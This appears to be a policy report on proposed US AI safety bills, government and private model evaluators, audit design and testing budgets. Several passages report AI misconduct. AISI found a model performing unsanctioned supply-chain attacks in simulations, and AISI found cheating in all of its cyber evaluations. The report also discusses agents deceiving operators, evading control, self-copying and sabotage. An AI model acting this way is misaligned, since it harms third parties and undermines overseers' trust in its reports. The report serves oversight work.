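The FRONTIER Act went to a House committee on 23 July 2026 with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its strictest duties apply to developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. The July text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires each of these developers to hire a licensed private verifier. The verifier must report at least every six months on whether the company controls catastrophic risks to an "acceptable" level.

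Unlike the EU's AI Act, the bill defines "acceptable". A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The bill therefore allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. Suppose two models each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people, or ten expected deaths. A model expected to save 1,000 lives through better medicine could pass, while one that only makes advertising cheaper might not. The verifier would need estimates of both the benefits and the risk, and the developer, which profits from the release, would probably supply much of the evidence on benefits.

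Developers wouldn't need anyone's approval to release a model, and a verifier's report could come months after the release. But a verifier who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

The Secretary can issue a provisional order before any technical assessment is ready. The developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. After receiving the order, the developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold one and decide. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, so if both use all their time, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. A final order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new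 finding based on the facts at that time.

At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. This is a light burden, because the Secretary also decides whether the evidence is adequate. Courts can't review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional grounds. Even then, a judge decides only whether the Secretary acted arbitrarily or unlawfully. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators face up to ten years in prison.

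The bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran focuses on making a shutdown technically possible. Roll Call reports that companies would have to build a "kill switch" into their most powerful models or pay up to $2 million a day. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day. Neither bill could do much about a model that people had already downloaded, because an order to the developer wouldn't delete their copies.

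### Government standards and licences

Proposals from autumn 2026 give the government a larger role in testing. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would have NIST write safety standards, with "continuous" testing against them. An aide told Roll Call that national security experts might test for weapons risks while private testers examined whether agents deceive their operators (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The aide left enforcement to later negotiations.

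The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the strongest of the current bills. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, so developers could release many new models before the tests began.

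Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the three bills compared that would create a full licensing system. A developer would need approval before each release, even if nobody had found a fault in the model.

### Reasonable care and imminent risk

The Senate draft would let the government block models and would impose a duty of care on companies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The final wording could differ from ordinary negligence law, but negligence cases show how courts usually apply such a duty.

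A court asks what a reasonable developer would have done, given what the defendant knew or should have known. It weighs the likelihood and size of the harm against the cost of preventing it. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under his formula, leaving out a precaution is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss. Suppose three more weeks of testing would cost a developer $20 million and reduce the chance of a $5 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. The tests would reduce the expected loss by $50 million, so a reasonable developer would run them. Courts seldom have such numbers, and the probability of a rare AI harm is usually unknown.

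Passing the tests that other developers use is evidence of care, because it suggests that informed people considered those tests sufficient. It is not usually a full defence, since a whole industry can be careless. In a 1932 case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios either, but Hand's court still held the owner responsible, partly because a suitable radio was cheap. A developer with a clean AdvBench result could likewise be careless if it ignored a known fault that the benchmark didn't cover. Congress could make passing a particular test a complete defence, but only by writing that into law.

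Under a duty of care, the court judges the developer's conduct, so a company can break the duty by skipping an obvious test even if its model turns out to be harmless. To stop a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, officials have to show that the risk exists. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is nearly the same threshold as in Illinois. The bill defines an imminent risk as "present or impending". Read literally, this means the risk has to exist now, even if the disaster might be months away. A cautious judge could read "imminent" more narrowly.

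Anthropic's draft puts a heavier burden on the government. Officials would have to prove an imminent risk in court before they could block a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* adds that the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency that could stop a release. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today.

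The June export controls support that argument, because officials imposed them without first persuading a judge. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness, because it would bar every federal official, including the president, from using any other law to restrict a model on the grounds that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. But companies would know which procedure to expect.

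The burden of proof matters most when evidence is limited, as it nearly always is for rare harms. In those cases, a model will often stay on the market if the government has to prove it dangerous, but will often be kept off under a licensing law that requires the developer to prove it safe.

### One model under three proposals

Suppose a large developer wants to release a model on Monday. The model gave no harmful answers to AdvBench's 520 prompts, but an outside red team got it to break into a replica of a water company's control system and change the chlorine dose. The developer has since added a filter against such attacks, which a government laboratory needs three more weeks to finish testing.

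Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the developer can probably release the model on Monday if it has given the department everything the department asked for. The bill requires the developer to "participate" but doesn't define the word. The department might argue that participating includes waiting for the result. Under that interpretation, a slow laboratory could hold up the model indefinitely, because the bill gives testers no deadline.

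Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer can release the model unless the Secretary intervenes. The Secretary can issue a provisional order only after making a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent. The red team's finding might justify an order, because poisoned water could seriously injure more than 50 people and nobody knows whether the filter works. The order could last 45 days, long enough for the laboratory to finish its test. If the laboratory needed 60 days, the Secretary would have to make a final finding on incomplete evidence or let the order lapse. A second provisional order would require materially different facts, which the completed test might provide.

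Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to go to court to stop the release. Its evidence would be one successful attack on a replica, and the developer says it has fixed the weakness. The unfinished test would leave a gap in the government's case, so the model would probably go on sale on Monday.

The clean benchmark makes little difference under any of the three bills, because it doesn't measure hacking. It wouldn't help the developer much in a later negligence case either. If someone used the model to poison a town's water, the court would ask why the developer hadn't waited three weeks to find out whether its filter worked.

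### Arguments over a mandatory gate

The best argument for a compulsory check before release is that it can prevent harms that no later fine or order could undo. But a check required only before public release would not have stopped the agent break-ins of 2026, which all happened during training or testing. The Hawley–Blumenthal ban has this gap, because it applies only when a developer gives outsiders access. The SAFE AI Act would close it by requiring tests before internal use.

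A release gate also delays useful models, and it can leave people using an old version when the new one is safer. Partial release would reduce this harm. A FRONTIER order, for example, can apply to particular users or purposes, so the Secretary could keep a model from the public while letting hospitals use it.

A deadline for the testers would limit the delay, but it can also let a developer release an untested model. Suppose the law gives a laboratory 30 days and treats a missed deadline as approval. If the laboratory can finish two tests a month and receives three models, the third goes on sale without a result, and customers may assume it passed. Lawmakers might borrow a compromise from American merger law, which generally makes companies planning a large merger wait 30 days but lets officials extend the wait by demanding more information. An AI law could allow a similar extension, start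 the 30 days only when the developer has handed over everything the laboratory needs, and require a public notice if a test remains unfinished.

Opponents also worry about competition. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation", and President Trump wrote that strong regulation would drive AI companies into bankruptcy, Solender reports. The FRONTIER Act's spending threshold exempts small companies from its toughest requirements, but the Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no revenue threshold, so a start-up that trained a large enough model would face the same minimum fine as Google. Both bills cover foreign developers that sell in the United States, but neither would slow a rival that sells only in other countries.

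Officials could misuse a power to block models by delaying a release by a company that had annoyed the president. The FRONTIER Act guards against this with written reasons, expiry dates, notice to Congress and court review. Still, a company could lose 45 days of sales before a judge considered whether the order was reasonable. Officials could also favour a friendly company by doing nothing, since under the bill the Secretary "may" issue an order but doesn't have to. Requiring the Secretary to answer each verifier's warning in writing would make this favouritism easier to see.

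The most practical objection is that the government isn't ready to decide which models can be released. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework and finds that its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that don't yet exist. The federal testing centre has a budget of only $10 million a year. The FRONTIER Act would postpone the checks if there were too few testers. The largest developers it covers would not need a verifier until a year after the government licensed the first one with room for a client, and they could keep releasing models until then.

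But if Congress waits for better methods, companies will keep judging their own models with the methods they have now. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups argue that the government must set binding standards because technology companies can't be trusted to set their own. Congress could start by letting the government block releases over dangers that testers can already measure fairly well, such as hacking ability, and require only disclosure for the rest.

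### Federal override of state laws

Congress can override state laws, which lawyers call preemption. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which doesn't. If Congress required an audit every year, Illinois could still require one every six months under a floor but not under a ceiling.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan argued for a single national framework in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which they wrote to introduce the Great American AI Act, the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), safety campaigner Brendan Steinhauser replied that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the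 draft could override the frontier laws of three states. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act narrowed the override of state law to three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The laws of California, New York and Illinois fall largely within those subjects. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws on fraud or discrimination. State attorneys general could also sue developers under the federal act.

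Under the override, a frontier developer with less than $50 million in revenue over three years would need no federal audit, and no state could require one. The bill bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations, which could mean any obligation beyond the federal ones or only those that states create later. If it means only later ones, Illinois could still enforce its audit requirement.

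Sponsors have since moved towards setting a federal minimum. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE and MONITOR Acts and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act all leave stronger state laws in place. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the SAFE proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling". Leaving state laws in place may have lost the FRONTIER Act some Republican support, since Obernolte is still in talks with Trahan but has not formally joined the new version. The Senate draft reported in September would override state laws, and Senator Ted Cruz wants a federal standard to deal with what he calls a "burgeoning patchwork". Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the sponsors may have to accept some preemption to win enough Republican votes.

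## Government institutes and private evaluators

A law that requires AI companies to pass a test needs somebody who can run the test. Government institutes, non-profit research groups and private firms already test advanced models, but mostly on terms the developers must agree to. Before giving any of them the job, lawmakers need to know what the testers can see, who pays them and whether they can keep up with new releases.

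### The British institute and its missing power

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the leading public evaluator. AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It tests models, often before release, for dangers including hacking ability, manipulation and attempts to evade human control.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI can't compel developers to share models and depends on their goodwill. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that the company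 had not submitted a model.

The Trump administration then reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI had gone 17 days without access, about half the average time between Anthropic's major releases that autumn.

An earlier British government plan would have given AISI a basis in law, but its aim was to strengthen voluntary cooperation, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In October 2026 ministers proposed a new clause for a cybersecurity bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

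A legal right of access to AI models might be hard to enforce. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report, lists the lack of such a right among ten gaps in British policy, but notes that most developers of the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law. Parliament could bar a company that refused testing from selling in Britain, but the company might accept losing those sales if its own government had told it to refuse.

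The committee also warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and found that, in simulations, the model carried out supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install) without permission. It did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI could publish this result but had no power to delay the model's release.

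### A joint evaluation in one week

AISI sometimes works with its American counterpart, called CAISI as of July 2026. That month the two institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They had little time because Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July, after which nobody would be able to recall it. The institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

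The institutes first used ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 real flaws in software that runs inside the Chrome browser. A model must turn each flaw into a working attack and gets partial credit for intermediate stages. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the best earlier model that anyone could download. But Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, in which the attacker runs code of their choice on the target. The best models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

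The testers then gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable had completed it in six and seven attempts out of ten.

One success in ten shows that the model can carry out the whole attack, but it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The institutes also list ways their network was easier to attack than a real one. Nobody was defending it, setting off an alarm had no consequences, and its builders had deliberately left a way in. The institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model.

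The evaluation gave both governments a quick comparison of Moonshot's model with models already in use. It had no pass mark, and neither institute could have stopped Moonshot from publishing the model.

### A hard test that fell at the first attempt

AISI has since designed a new test, Zero Energy, with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Its network has stronger defences and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

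Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. If the runs are independent, 12 successes out of 12 put the true success rate above about 78% with 95% confidence, which is enough to show that the model usually succeeds on this test.

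AISI tested the models' capabilities with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result doesn't show what a criminal could do with the public version. Defenders can still use it to see what to prepare for. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

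The result also shows how quickly a test can become less useful. Experts spent five months building Zero Energy, and the models solved it on their first try. The test can still identify models weaker than these two, but it can't show which of two stronger models is more dangerous.

### What a private evaluator can negotiate

METR, the non-profit that investigated Anthropic's 2026 incidents, also gets its access by agreement. It relies on donations and doesn't charge AI companies for evaluations, although some have given it free model access and computing credits. A developer therefore has no fees to withhold from METR, but it can stop sharing its models.

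METR's reports on two OpenAI models from 2025 describe the time and access it had. It tested o3 before release "in a relatively short time" with simple agent software, and warned that more effort might have gotten better performance from the model. For GPT-5, OpenAI also let METR read the model's written reasoning and answered questions about its training. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research, copying itself or sabotaging an AI company.

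That conclusion rested partly on OpenAI's answers, which METR couldn't fully check. METR had also signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this, so readers could take it into account, but a regulator that relied on such reports would need to know whether the developer had asked for changes.

### Four levels of assurance

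*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) that would indicate how much an audit can establish. Many contributors work for groups that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and those groups could gain work from the proposal.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
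| AAL-1 | Tests over a limited period, and much information that the company supplies | How a particular system behaves, if the company's information is right | Yes, the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More internal information and fewer unchecked statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across all relevant systems and processes | The same, with greater confidence | Not yet |
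| AAL-4 | Continuous checks designed to withstand deception | That the company isn't deceiving the auditor about anything important | Not yet |

The level of access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. To check that a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, an outsider can ask it. To check that the company tested the same version it released, the auditor needs its internal records. To find out whether managers overruled a safety team, the auditor has to read minutes and interview staff.

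Some claims concern models that an outsider can't test. Suppose a company says it has stopped training a dangerous model. An auditor could compare the company's total computing with what its declared projects used. If those projects account for only 70%, the auditor has a reason to ask about the rest. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how companies allocate their computing, as well as their models' internal workings, training processes and governance records.

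Deeper access also creates risks for the company, since an auditor could leak trade secrets or help someone steal a model. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few auditors, on the company's premises. They also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. Findings from an audit done with web access switched off, for example, would lapse when the company switched it on.

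### Licensed verifiers and legal protection

The government could also set the goals and license several private verifiers, which would compete to develop better tests. The FRONTIER Act in Congress follows this model and would require the largest developers to hire a verifier.

State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's SB 813 in 2025. In its original form, the bill would have had the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. A developer that obtained a certificate could have used it as a defence if somebody sued over an injury or damaged property.

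Legal protection gives companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also to seek the easiest certificate. Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance of paying $1 billion in damages, an expected cost of $10 million. A certificate that blocks the claim is worth buying for $2 million even if the developer learns nothing from the tests. If the certificate turns out to be wrong, the victims still have no claim against the company best able to pay.

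They might not recover much from anyone else. A verifier with $20 million of insurance could cover only 2% of a $1 billion loss. Suing a government tester would also be hard. American law generally shields federal agencies from claims over policy judgements, and British courts seldom make public bodies pay for failing to prevent harm caused by others.

A narrower form of protection would keep some of the incentive. It could cover only the model version and the dangers that the verifier tested, and end if the developer had withheld information. For example, a certificate showing that a model refuses harmful requests would not protect the developer if the model hacked a water company. Legislators could also have courts treat the certificate as evidence of reasonable care and weigh it with the other evidence.

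*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the centrist think tank Third Way, compares licensed verifiers with direct testing by CAISI. A government centre has clear authority and easier access to classified information. But agencies can take years to decide, while new models appear within months, and a president could misuse the power to block a release. Sexton cites the June 2026 export controls on Fable 5 as an example of such interference.

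Private verifiers might work faster and would be more independent of the White House. But they would have more trouble getting classified information, and because the developers would pay them, they could end up approving models without real scrutiny. Sexton also objects that the FRONTIER Act does not require anyone to decide before release whether a model should reach the public. And because only the Commerce Secretary could stop a model, the bill would keep much of the political risk that private verifiers are supposed to remove.

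### Enron's auditor and the question of who pays

Financial auditing shows what can happen when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an American energy company that hid debts and losses in separate partnerships. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. In early 2001 Andersen's partners discussed the risks of keeping Enron as a client, noted that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. That November Enron lowered its previously reported profits by nearly $600 million, and it went bankrupt the following month.

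Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and had plenty of qualified staff, so a test of competence wouldn't have prevented this. Accreditation is still useful for AI, where anyone can currently claim to be an auditor. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain's national accreditation service could certify AI assurance firms. But accreditation protects independence only if the accreditor watches how firms behave and can withdraw its approval.

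Congress responded to Enron in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can punish them. Congress also stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required lead audit partners to rotate after five years. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. The accounting board alone hasn't made auditing reliable. In 2023 its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined, though they tend to pick riskier audits. Listed companies fund the board through a shared levy, but they still choose and pay their own auditors.

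A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a bigger change. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and three other economists randomly chose half of the factories in the study and assigned auditors to them at random. They paid these auditors a fixed fee from a common pool and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

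The economists made all these changes at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Pollution is also easier to check than AI risk, because a second person can put a probe in the same chimney. Regulators could repeat an AI benchmark in the same way, but they couldn't do this with a judgement that a company's safety culture is sound.

For AI, each large developer could pay a fee into a common fund, and a regulator could assign auditors at random from an accredited list. Random assignment would prevent developers from choosing a lenient auditor and officials from choosing one for political reasons. Rotating audit firms would be harder, since few evaluators have the skills and each would need time to learn a new company's systems. Changing only the lead auditors within a firm, as American accounting law requires, would lose less knowledge. Illinois, by contrast,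 will let each developer choose and pay its own auditor.

### Budgets and the pace of releases

| Body | Power to demand access | Money and staff | What happens to its findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | None | £66 million a year from the government, more than 100 technical staff | Publishes many of them, including unfavourable ones |
| US centre (CAISI until October 2026) | None | $10 million to $15 million a year from the government | Had stopped publishing its research by November 2026 |
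| EU AI Office | Can demand models, code and documents | 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety | The European Commission can order changes or a recall |
| METR | None | Donations | Publishes on terms agreed with the developer |
| Verifier under the FRONTIER Act | The developer has to hire one | Fees from developers | Has to warn the Commerce Secretary of an imminent catastrophic risk |

The Associated Press reported in November that the US centre had $10 million in funding, while Sexton's figure, from August, was $15 million. Even the higher figure is less than a fifth of AISI's budget. Sexton writes that people across the political spectrum consider the centre understaffed and underfunded, and wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year.

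If five developers each released a major model every five weeks, close to Anthropic's pace in autumn 2026, there would be 52 models a year to evaluate. A $15 million budget would allow about $290,000 for each, including salaries and developing new tests. AISI's budget would allow about £1.3 million, and Sexton's $100 million about $1.9 million. If each evaluation took three weeks, three would be under way at any time. The EU could then assign about 12 of its 38 safety specialists to each, but nobody would be left to read the companies' reports or investigate incidents. More than 20 new models would come out in the five months that experts spent building Zero Energy.

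Testers can save money by running fewer trials, but may miss what a model can do. In July 2026 AISI warned that cheap tests may understate cyber risks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that fails when its computing budget runs out might have succeeded with a larger one. People also have to study what the models did, because a score alone may not reveal cheating, which AISI found in all its evaluations of cyber capability.

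Sharing the work would help more. AISI gives away Inspect, its testing software, and several other national institutes already use it. AISI has also released a program that runs a test only until the estimate is precise enough. Governments could divide the subjects, with one institute building hacking tests and another building biology tests, if developers gave each institute access.

AISI has the resources to test selected models for selected dangers. The US centre could not test every major release in depth on its present budget, so requiring its approval by law would lead to either long queues or superficial tests. More money would not fix this immediately, because governments recruit from the same small group of specialists as the AI companies and pay them less.
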